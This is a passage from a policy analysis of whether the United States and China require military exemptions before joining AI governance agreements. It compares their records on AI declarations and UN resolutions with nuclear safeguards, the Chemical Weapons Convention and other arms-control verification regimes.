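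China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account, and neither government appears to have published a text. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration that day. It said that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. It also covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, according to Reuters and *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026). Neither account lists AI among its subjects. A sentence on human control of nuclear decisions would have fitted the declaration well, but Russia would have had to accept it, so its absence is weak evidence about what Trump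 and Xi had agreed between themselves.

Bessent's account is plausible, since China has asked for human control of weapons in every major paper since 2021, though he had some reason to play up the conversation because the trip had produced few tangible results. It is unclear whether Xi believes he made the United States a promise. Until Beijing confirms that he did, the Shenzhen conversation doesn't yet count as participation, and it is much weaker evidence than Lima, where both governments recorded the same commitment.

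If Bessent is right, the new understanding is broader than the one in Lima. It would cover conventional weapons and renew the commitment on nuclear ones, since a nuclear strike is a major military action. The renewal would be significant because five months earlier Trump had rescinded the memorandum behind Biden's rule on nuclear decisions.

The understanding evidently did not depend on better relations over technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, but that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

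### What human involvement would require

Bessent described the understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would restrict armies far more than the last.

| Use of AI | Human involved in any military decision | Human involved in launching a major operation |
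|---|---|---|
| Software ranks buildings and an officer chooses which to strike | Allowed, if the officer really decides | Allowed |
| A loitering munition finds a radar and attacks it without further approval | Arguably forbidden | Allowed |
| A ship's defences fire at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Depends on whether watching counts | Allowed |
| A computer orders a nuclear strike by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |

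The broader version could force both militaries to change weapons they already have or want. For example, a sailor may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, so a rule requiring approval for each defensive shot could get the crew killed.

The narrower version would change almost nothing. Generals plan major operations for weeks and political leaders approve them, so a human is involved long before the first shot. An army could then let software choose every target and still keep the promise. Bessent returned to the narrower version when he explained why competition would not affect the agreement, which suggests that it is closer to what the leaders discussed. But he was speaking in a television interview, so his exact wording is weak evidence.

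Even the broader version does not define "involved". An officer who studies each target for ten minutes is involved, and so perhaps is one who approves a list of 80 targets in the same time. In 2016 China dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague, and the same criticism applies to Bessent's wording.

### Unofficial work on definitions

American and Chinese experts have discussed these questions in more detail than their governments have in public. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, have held unofficial talks on AI and security. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two teams. They wrote in 2020 that the participants had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how humans should supervise such weapons.

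The participants also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Without one, the two governments could both promise to restrict "autonomous weapons" and mean different weapons. For example, a loitering munition that its operator can recall is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, but it falls outside the ban China suggested in 2022.

A glossary can also help with *confidence-building*, small steps that make each side's behaviour easier for the other to predict. For example, the two militaries could explain how they test a weapon before it enters service, or give each other notice of exercises with uncrewed aircraft. Such steps reveal far less than inspections, but they work only if both sides mean the same thing by "test" or "uncrewed aircraft".

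The Brookings–Tsinghua talks show that well-connected experts from both countries can discuss military AI without first agreeing to exempt it. They are poor evidence of what either government would sign, because the participants can't commit their governments and can explore ideas that officials would have to reject. After seven years of these talks, the two governments' only confirmed commitment on military AI is still the one made in Lima.

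Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. If they published a joint statement on military AI there, its wording would show whether they meant to cover individual weapons or only the decision to start a major operation.

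## Binding treaties with inspections that the two powers have accepted

None of the AI agreements that the United States and China have joined includes inspections. To test whether the two powers need a military carve-out only when an agreement is binding and has inspections, we therefore have to look at treaties on other technologies. Both have accepted nuclear safeguards that exclude their armed forces, but they have also accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers them.

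### Nuclear safeguards and the American exclusion

Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only for members without nuclear weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists the five that qualify: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

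This one-sidedness follows from the treaty's purpose. Safeguards exist to reveal secret weapons programmes, and these five countries had open ones, so finding warhead material in an American weapons plant, for example, would have revealed nothing new.

Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community nevertheless opposed the one-sided rule in 1967, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Part of their worry was commercial, since inspections would burden only their nuclear industries. The United States responded by offering to open its own facilities to inspection. Its agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1980 and excludes only facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance", as quoted by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.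 The United States draws up the list of eligible facilities and can remove one when it sees fit.

China made a similar offer in 1985, surprising delegates at the IAEA's annual conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. It signed its agreement in 1988, four years before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By April 2026 it had submitted 30 facilities, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

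The IAEA applies safeguards at only a few of the sites the two countries have offered. In 2024 it applied them at a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China and at one storage site in the United States, according to a yearly survey by Hiroshima Prefecture (2026). Their agreements also allow both governments to withdraw material from safeguards.

The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors *complementary access*, the right to visit more places to check for undeclared nuclear work. The five nuclear-weapon states did not have to accept it, but each signed a version it had written for itself. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) found that the American and Chinese versions differ greatly.

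The United States adopted the whole model text but added a national security exclusion. It need not apply the protocol where that would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related locations or information. As with the exception in the Council of Europe's AI convention, the government decides for itself when the exclusion applies. It does not have to give a reason to the IAEA or to other countries. The exclusion covers everything under the Defense Department's jurisdiction, including some sites that contractors own and run.

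If the IAEA asks to visit a national laboratory where civilian reactor research takes place next to warhead work, American officials can refuse access to both areas. They can also choose *managed access*, in which inspectors enter but the hosts cover or remove anything sensitive. The model protocol allows managed access for purposes such as protecting commercial secrets, and the United States extended it to national security.

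Congress added more protection in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* calls American acceptance of the protocol "completely voluntary". A later part of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars officials from declaring any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance or opening it to the IAEA. Inspectors may take environmental samples only if the president finds it necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared work in a country without nuclear weapons, and setting a good example is not a valid basis for that finding.

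China's protocol took effect in March 2002, almost seven years before the American one, making China the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force. But it covers only China's dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons, and it omits complementary access, the right of inspectors to enter sites. China therefore had no need for a national security exclusion. The American protocol opened more sites to inspectors than China's did, despite its express military carve-out.

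Nuclear safeguards fit the claim about carve-outs well. The United States clearly wanted its exclusion, since it added it to a model text that didn't have one. But neither power received limits on its rival's weapons in return for accepting these inspections. A government that excludes its armed forces from voluntary inspections might still open some military sites if its rival had to do the same.

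### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same limits on the United States and China, which both ratified it in April 1997, days before it took effect. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*.

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts military purposes only if they are unconnected with chemical weapons. An army may keep a toxic rocket fuel, for example, because it doesn't use the fuel to poison anyone. The exemption depends on what a chemical is for, so an army laboratory has no more right to make nerve gas than a private company does.

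Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare any chemical weapons and related facilities they have had since 1946. They must also declare industrial sites that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit declared facilities to check the declarations.

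The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules are strictest for the weapons themselves. The text published by the University of Oslo opens every place where a member stores or destroys them to systematic inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments. In the United States these places were mostly army depots, and the army finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. China declared no stockpile of its own, so it had less to open to inspection, although inspectors have monitored the destruction of weapons that Japanese forces abandoned there.

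Routine visits cannot find a weapon that a government has hidden at an undeclared site, so the convention also provides for *challenge inspections*. Any member can request one at any location in another member's territory, and Article IX obliges the other member to allow it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. With 41 members, that takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

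The United States and China gave up the right to block inspections of their own bases under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the MIRI draft treaty on AI would let either country block them.

The host of a challenge inspection gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. In the meantime, the inspectors can photograph vehicles leaving the site and take samples of air and soil around it.

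Once inspectors are inside, managed access begins. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict laboratory tests to whether particular chemicals are present. Inspectors may have to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering all of them. A host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not breaking the rules, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

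### The president's power to refuse

The 1998 U.S. law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention itself contains no such right. A host country may limit what inspectors see, but it must still let them in.

If the president used this power to stop a challenge inspection, the United States would very probably be in breach of the convention, because a state can't use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. The power is therefore not a carve-out that other members have accepted. But it could keep inspectors out of a military base much as an agreed carve-out would, and other governments could pass similar laws.

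The same law requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the site's owner does not consent. A judge must find probable cause, which may be difficult if the accusation is based on another country's secret intelligence. The requirement matters most for private companies, since the government can consent to inspections of its own bases.

We don't know whether a president would refuse a challenge inspection, because no government is known to have requested one. When the United States believed that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons in April 2018, it bombed suspected sites instead of requesting an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have used the treaty. The OPCW was still reporting on its readiness for such an inspection in July 2025 (*Update on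 the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*).

Despite these doubts, the convention shows that the two powers do not always reject binding treaties with inspections at military sites. The American army accepted years of routine inspections at its depots, which is better evidence than a right that nobody has used. However, the United States gave up fairly little, because Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing chemical weapons, more than a decade before the country ratified the convention.

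### Military radio and landmines

Some binding treaties do exempt armed forces. The United States and China both belong to the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies. Under Article 48 of its constitution, members "retain their entire freedom" over military radio installations. Those installations must still, so far as possible, follow the rules on distress calls and harmful interference. A navy can choose its own radar, for example, but should try to keep it from interfering with distress calls.

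This clause is weak evidence of what either power demands today, because similar wording appeared in the 1906 radio convention. The exemption also does little harm to other members. An armed force that ignored the frequency plan would often disrupt its own communications, so it has reason to cooperate even without inspections. Civil aviation law also excludes military aircraft, and climate reporting rules exclude emissions from some multilateral military operations.

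The 1997 landmine convention bans all anti-personnel mines. In the final talks, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines were part of the defence against a North Korean invasion. The other governments refused, and Bill Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. China has not joined either.

This is one of the clearest cases of a power asking for a military exemption, failing to get it and staying out. But the exemption it wanted was for one type of weapon, mainly in one place. Both powers have joined a separate agreement, the amended mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines without banning them. For example, it requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable. Both were therefore willing to accept binding limits on a weapon they wanted to keep, although the protocol has no inspections.

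### Why treaties cover some weapons and exempt others

These outcomes may depend on how useful the weapon is, whether a rival accepts the same limits, and whether inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets. The table also includes the nuclear missile treaties between the United States and Russia, which China never joined.

| Subject | Useful to the armed forces? | Does a rival accept the same limits? | Can inspectors check without learning secrets? | Result |
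|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Little by the 1990s | Yes | Mostly | Both powers covered |
| Long-range nuclear missiles | Very | Yes, Russia | Mostly | United States covered, China outside |
| Nuclear safeguards | Very | No | Not at weapons sites | Both powers' weapons exempt |
| Military radio | Very | Not needed | No inspections | Exempt |
| Anti-personnel mines | Somewhat | No, North Korea stayed out | No routine inspections | Both powers outside |

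Few weapons matter more to the United States than its long-range nuclear missiles, yet it let Soviet and later Russian inspectors visit its missile bases, so a weapon's usefulness doesn't alone decide whether a country will accept inspections. According to Wasil and colleagues, the START I treaty allowed short-notice visits and round-the-clock monitoring at certain facilities, where inspectors could check any vehicle or container big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Missiles are large and easy to count, and counting them reveals little about how to build them.

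The United States accepted Russian inspections because its own inspectors got the same access in Russia. These reciprocal inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear missiles. In its April 2026 report, China said that expecting it to join American and Russian disarmament talks at this stage was unfair and unrealistic because its nuclear force is much smaller than theirs. A limit with the same terms for both sides may look one-sided to the weaker power, which must show where its few weapons are. China accepts that verification can make disarmament treaties more credible, but wants each treaty to have its own methods.

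China has been more willing to host instruments that detect only a banned act. The nuclear test ban treaty relies on a worldwide network of sensors that can detect explosions from far away. A seismic station detects a bomb test without showing how the bomb works. China says it has built 10 of the 11 stations planned on its territory, though this cooperation is voluntary because neither power has ratified the treaty.

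These five cases are too few to separate the effects of the three differences, and both powers may have changed their minds since they joined these treaties. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, 170 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Russia voted against. China reports that it supported the group.

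### Inspecting a frontier training run

The two powers would give up more by limiting the training of the most capable models than they did by renouncing chemical weapons, because their armed forces, companies and hospitals all want better models. Frontier training is closer to nuclear missiles in how much they would give up, but it also makes money, which makes a limit harder to agree on.

Both powers could accept the same limit, since each has developers near the frontier, but they might disagree about whether it was fair. The Trump administration wants a lasting lead, which a common limit could erode, while China might object that the limit would stop it from catching up. Still, the best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, a much smaller gap than the difference of thousands of warheads in nuclear weapons.

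Inspectors could check some things about training without learning secrets. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The MIRI draft of 2025 therefore requires governments to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so the largest cluster that could legally go undeclared would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations. This means inspectors can concentrate on larger sites.

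The procedures for chemical inspections would work badly at those sites. Suppose inspectors suspect that an army data centre with 10,000 H100 chips is breaking the limit. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they can complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 69 hours. If the army had the same 108 hours to let the inspectors in, it could start a banned run when they landed and finish more than a day before the deadline.

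Watching the exits wouldn't help much either, because a finished model can be sent out over a cable or carried on a drive in someone's pocket, and the chemical convention does not let inspectors search staff on their way out. Chemical weapons are easier to track because they leave in vehicles and may leave traces in the soil. Managed access would cause a further problem, because it allows the host to cover computers and log them off. This hides little of importance to inspectors at a chemical plant, but it may hide everything they came to check at a data centre.

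Constant monitoring, like that at some missile facilities, would suit training better than occasional visits. The MIRI draft takes this approach at sensitive sites. Ideally, a monitoring device would report only whether a run had exceeded the limit, much as a chemist can test for nerve gas without identifying everything else in a sample.

Such a device would have to resist tampering by the government that hosts it. The host would also need to be sure that the device was not a spying tool or a hidden off switch. An off switch is a particularly serious worry for the United States, since NSPM-11 orders agencies to prevent adversaries from disabling AI that their personnel rely on. American and Chinese engineers might have to design and test the device together, which the findings of Bucknall and colleagues suggest may be feasible.

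In the bargaining model, a government refuses to open its armed forces to inspection when the harm from exposed secrets outweighs what it gains from its rival's restraint. Better monitoring of frontier training could reduce that harm considerably. The claim that the United States and China need military carve-outs to accept inspections may therefore hold only with today's monitoring tools.

### Inspecting military AI already in use

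Military AI already in service is much harder to inspect. Armed forces also have more reason to protect it, because American forces have used AI to identify targets in a recent war. Both powers could accept a rule such as human approval for every attack, but neither could easily tell whether the other was following it.

Inspectors could verify a limit on the number of loitering munitions by counting them, as easily as they could count missiles. But a munition that requires an officer's approval to strike may look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. An army could show inspectors the version that requires approval and install the other later the same day.

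To be more certain, inspectors would have to read the software, which might include a list of the radar signals that the munition looks for. An enemy who knew the list could change its signals to hide from the munition. Covering up the list would keep it secret, but even a full reading of the software would not show which version the army would load in wartime.

A language model that ranks buildings for a targeting staff would also be hard to inspect. Inspectors could ask for records of who approved each strike, but those records would reveal intelligence sources and methods, and an army could falsify them. Governments might be able to examine selected records after a particular accident. They would learn less than from regular inspections, but the army would have to disclose only records about that accident.

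Inspections are therefore more promising for military training runs than for weapons in the field. A treaty could let inspectors monitor large training runs at both military and civilian sites, and rely on each country's declarations about how its military uses the resulting models. This would exempt deployed systems from inspection but keep the armed forces subject to limits on training.

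## Which explanation fits the record

Treaties on other technologies suggest what the two powers might accept in a binding AI agreement. The table compares the AI texts to help explain what the two have done so far. It leaves out the Shenzhen understanding, which China has not confirmed; the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose scope is unclear; and the 2024 and 2026 resolutions on autonomous weapons, whose published vote totals don't show how the two powers voted.

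| Text | Scope | Form | Leader and forum | United States | China | Reported reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, Feb 2023 | Military | Declaration | Netherlands, REAIM | Endorsed | Endorsed | – |
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | Silent | Declaration | UK, AI summit | Signed | Signed | – |
| US Political Declaration, Nov 2023 | Military | Declaration | US, own initiative | Wrote it | Did not endorse | – |
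| Autonomous weapons, Dec 2023 | Military | Resolution | Austria, UN | Apparently in favour | Abstained | – |
| Resolution 78/265, Mar 2024 | Civilian-only | Resolution | US, UN | Led | Co-sponsored | – |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Silent | Declaration | South Korea, AI summit | Signed | Did not sign | – |
| Resolution 78/311, Jul 2024 | Civilian-only | Resolution | China, UN | Co-sponsored | Led | – |
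| AI convention, Sep 2024 | Civilian-only | Treaty | Council of Europe | Signed, not ratified | Could not join | – |
| Blueprint for Action, Sep 2024 | Military | Declaration | South Korea, REAIM | Endorsed | Did not endorse | – |
| Lima understanding, Nov 2024 | Military | Leaders' understanding | Bilateral | Affirmed | Affirmed | – |
| Resolution 79/239, Dec 2024 | Military | Resolution | Netherlands and South Korea, UN | Co-sponsored | Vote not reported | – |
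| Paris declaration, Feb 2025 | Silent | Declaration | France, AI summit | Did not sign | Signed | US: excessive regulation |
| UN panel and dialogue, Aug 2025 | Civilian-only | Resolution | Costa Rica and Spain, UN | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | – |
| AI in nuclear command, Oct 2025 | Military | Resolution | Mexico, UN | Against | Abstained | – |
| Resolution 80/58, Nov 2025 | Military | Resolution | Netherlands and South Korea, UN | Against | In favour | US: UN control over AI |
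| Autonomous weapons, Nov 2025 | Military | Resolution | Austria, UN | Against | Abstained | – |
| Pathways to Action, Feb 2026 | Military | Declaration | Spain, REAIM | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | – |
| Panel appointments, Feb 2026 | Civilian-only | UN decision | UN | Against | In favour | US: UN overreach |
| New Delhi declaration, Feb 2026 | Silent | Declaration | India, AI summit | Endorsed | Endorsed | – |
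| AI dialogue and incident channel, Sep 2026 | Silent | Leaders' understanding | Bilateral | Agreed | Agreed | – |
| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | Apparently silent | Declaration | France | Did not sign | Did not sign | – |
| Mandate to draft autonomous weapons rules, Nov 2026 | Military | Conference decision | CCW | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | – |
| Russian draft, Nov 2026 | Civilian-only | Draft resolution | Russia, UN | Against | Vote not reported | US: favours some technologies |

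### Acceptances by scope

Acceptance here means joining a consensus or anything stronger, so an abstention does not count. That gives 23 decisions for the United States and 20 for China. China has three fewer because it could not join the Council of Europe's convention and its votes on two resolutions are not reported. Each power accepted four of the six silent texts, so the counts depend partly on how those texts are classified.

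| Grouping | US, no military coverage | US, military | China, no military coverage | China, military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent texts left out | 4 of 6 | 7 of 11 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 10 |
| Silent texts counted as civilian | 8 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Silent texts counted as military | 4 of 6 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 16 |
| Silent texts and recorded votes left out | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |

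The United States accepted texts with and without a military carve-out at almost the same rate, about two thirds in each case. This holds whichever group includes the texts that are silent on military use. Excluding recorded votes raises both rates, because most US refusals were votes at the UN.

China accepted civilian-only texts far more often than military ones, and the gap remains in every row. If China's eight acceptances had fallen at random among the 14 civilian-only and military texts, they would have included all four civilian-only texts about 7 per cent of the time. That is suggestive, but two of those four texts concern the same UN panel, so they are hardly independent. However, counting only formal texts as agreements would exclude the Lima understanding and the CCW mandate, which would cut China's military acceptances to two of eight.

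Another way to compare explanations is to turn each into a crude rule and count how many decisions it gets right.

| Rule | US decisions, of 23 | China's decisions, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every text | 15 | 12 |
| Refuses only texts on military AI | 12 | 14 |
| Refuses every text after January 2025 | 19 | – |
| Refuses only texts led by the US or its allies outside the UN | – | 14 |

The carve-out rule fits the United States' record less well than assuming that the country accepts every agreement. It fits China's record slightly better than that assumption does, and exactly as well as the rule about forums.

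### The change of administration

The Biden administration accepted all 11 texts that came up during its term, six of them on military AI, while the second Trump administration has accepted four of 12. The change of administration explains more of the American record than any other single fact, including why the United States co-sponsored a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed its successor a year later.

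The change of administration in Washington doesn't explain why Trump's officials accepted four of the texts, or why they did not block the UN panel in August 2025 but voted against its members six months later. A Democratic president might also have opposed the resolution on nuclear command, so that vote is doubtful evidence for this explanation. The change also doesn't explain China's refusals, several of which came before it.

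Whether a text covers military use may still matter somewhat to the current administration. It accepted one of three civilian-only texts, two of four that don't mention military use, and one of five military ones. With numbers this small, one different decision would change the pattern.

The timing also doesn't show why the United States stopped participating. Whether a carve-out could bring it back depends on what the new administration objects to.

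### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt by international organisations to take central control of AI or govern it worldwide (Arms Control Today, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on dealing with AI disasters.

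In the recording published by UN Transcripts, Kratsios argued that broad over-regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed worries about "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, and if he is right, global rules would have little to prevent.

He also said he expected military AI to help commanders decide faster, warned that improper use could erode deterrence, and promised that American national security systems would meet the standards in American law. He never suggested that exempting armed forces would make global governance acceptable.

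The policy has a commercial side. Kratsios advertised a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the executive order behind it aims to have countries worldwide adopt American technology, standards and governance models. A government that hopes other countries will adopt its own rules has reason to resist shared international rules, whether or not they cover military AI.

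American officials took part in the Security Council debate, which covered military AI, but skipped the launch of the UN dialogue the next day, which excluded it. If US participation hinged on military carve-outs, we would expect the opposite. However, the United States has a veto in the Security Council and none in the dialogue, which might also explain the difference.

The position has hardly changed since. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios repeated it in New Delhi that February, before a summit declaration that his government then endorsed. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would "control and stifle" AI. He added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.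 Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would extend the objection to strict domestic rules. In either version, the objection covers civilian AI.

This explanation fits the American votes against the panel's members, the Russian draft and the 2025 resolution on military AI. It fits the Paris declaration and the Pathways document only loosely, because neither gave an international body authority over anyone. It does not explain the panel itself, which the United States did not block a month after the export order.

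A narrower version, that the administration objects mainly to processes it cannot block, does better. It would explain why the administration accepted the CCW mandate, since the CCW works by consensus, and would also explain its talks with China. But this version was fitted to the cases after the fact. It matches eight of the administration's 12 decisions, which is one more than the carve-out rule and no better than guessing "no" every time. The evidence for it comes from the stated reasons, because American officials have repeatedly complained about the UN's role and have never publicly offered to join in return for a military exemption.

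### China's choice of forum

China has taken the opposite position just as consistently. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" in July 2024, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. At the Security Council in September 2025, just before Kratsios spoke, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN in AI governance and welcomed the panel and the dialogue.

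In the same speech, Ma repeated China's requests for prudence and human control in military AI. He also called the Security Council's role in AI governance indispensable. Russia's delegate, by contrast, doubted that AI in general belonged before the Council and complained that the West had too many of its seats. China's preference for the UN is therefore not an attempt to limit the discussion to civilian AI.

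China accepted six of nine texts in UN forums, counting the CCW as one, and three of the eight that the United States or its allies led elsewhere. The most useful comparison is between the Blueprint, which China refused, and resolution 80/58, which it supported. RSIS describes the UN resolutions that South Korea and the Netherlands sponsored as a way to bring ideas from the REAIM summits to more countries. China also co-sponsored the American resolution of March 2024, so the forum seems to matter more to China than which country proposes the text.

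The rule has plenty of exceptions. China accepted the Call to Action, the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris declaration, although American allies led all three outside the UN. It also abstained on three UN resolutions. Two of those were about autonomous weapons, which China would rather discuss in the CCW. Allowing for that preference would raise the rule's score to 16 of 20, but it would be another adjustment made after the outcomes were known.

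The forum also does not fully explain the gap between China's acceptance of civilian and military texts. In UN forums, China accepted all four civilian-only texts and two of the five military ones. Among texts led by the United States or its allies outside the UN, it accepted two of the four that do not mention military use and one of the four military ones. This is the best evidence in the record that military coverage affects whether China accepts a text.

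The Lima understanding and the 2026 AI dialogue also took place outside the UN. China might welcome such deals because, as Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (2026), Xi likes being treated as Washington's principal counterpart and Beijing wants status and influence without the burdens that usually come with them. Talks between the two leaders offer that status, and so does a leading position among developing countries at the UN. A summit where China is one of 60 signatories to a text that South Korea drafted offers much less status.

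### Nuclear weapons and other particular clauses

Sometimes a government accepts most of a text but rejects it because of one passage. The most likely example is wording on nuclear weapons, which could explain why China refused the Blueprint and why neither the United States nor China supported the resolution on nuclear command.

The nuclear clause doesn't explain why the United States endorsed the Blueprint, or why neither power endorsed the Pathways document, which had no such clause. According to RSIS, the Pathways document also omitted two other core recommendations from the expert commission that advised the summits: a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. If any of the three had been the only obstacle, omitting it should have made endorsement more likely.

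American objections to particular wording in the 2025 resolution on military AI are hard to take at face value, because the United States voted against three paragraphs that it had co-sponsored a year earlier. Its complaint that the Russian draft favoured some technologies is more believable, because other governments had raised similar concerns about the draft's treatment of open-source AI.

After a country refuses to sign an agreement, someone can always blame one of the dozens of clauses in the text, and that explanation is hard to refute. It can be tested only if negotiators remove the clause and ask the country again. The Pathways document is the closest example of such a test in the record.

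### Texts that ask for little

Only one of the 23 texts would create legal obligations on AI, and the United States has not ratified it. Most of the others contain recommendations, promises of further talks or descriptions of what the signatories already do. Signing these commits a country to little, which would explain why both powers accepted so many, including those on military AI.

Vague wording makes agreement easier still, because each government can give it the meaning it prefers. Liu describes an example unrelated to AI. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, both governments announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House linked the phrase to fairness and reciprocity and made new boards on trade and investment the centrepiece. China linked it to keeping competition within limits and respecting China's core interests, above all over Taiwan; the White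 House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan. Neither side had to give anything up to use the phrase. An agreement on "human involvement" in military decisions could work the same way.

This explanation doesn't account for refusals of undemanding agreements. Trump's officials declined the Paris declaration but endorsed the equally undemanding one in New Delhi. China endorsed one REAIM declaration and refused the next, although the second would also have committed it to very little. The agreements that governments accepted all seem to have demanded little, but politics may still decide which undemanding texts a government signs.

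Expected benefits also matter. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials first treated the capabilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to a limited group, as American hype. They then began to worry that American companies could keep such tools from China while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed to them. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks and crisis communication. The two governments announced their incident channel four months later. If she is right, China had a security motive for joining an arrangement that has no military carve-out.

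### The selection problem

All these counts are seriously flawed because they include only finished texts. Diplomats usually drop a proposal once a major power makes clear that it will refuse to sign. A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is missing from the table partly because the United States, under both Biden and Trump, helped block negotiations on one. If ten strict proposals on military AI had failed this way, counting each as a refusal would cut the American record on military texts from seven of 11 to seven of 21, and the carve-out rule would look much better. The Biden administration's perfect score is suspect for the same reason, particularly because the administration wrote or led two of the 11 texts.

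Selection can also exaggerate the importance of carve-outs. The Council of Europe's defence exclusion, for example, is much older than any talks on an AI treaty. When a government joins an agreement with an exclusion like that, its participation is counted as evidence that the carve-out mattered, even if nobody had asked for it.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Three of the American votes against military texts came in one session of the First Committee, under the same officials and general instructions, so they may reflect a single decision.

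Governments' stated reasons are limited evidence of their motives. A government may complain about UN overreach because that sounds better than admitting that its armed forces want to avoid restrictions. It might also cite its armed forces to win an exemption it does not need. China has given no reasons for refusing the REAIM texts.

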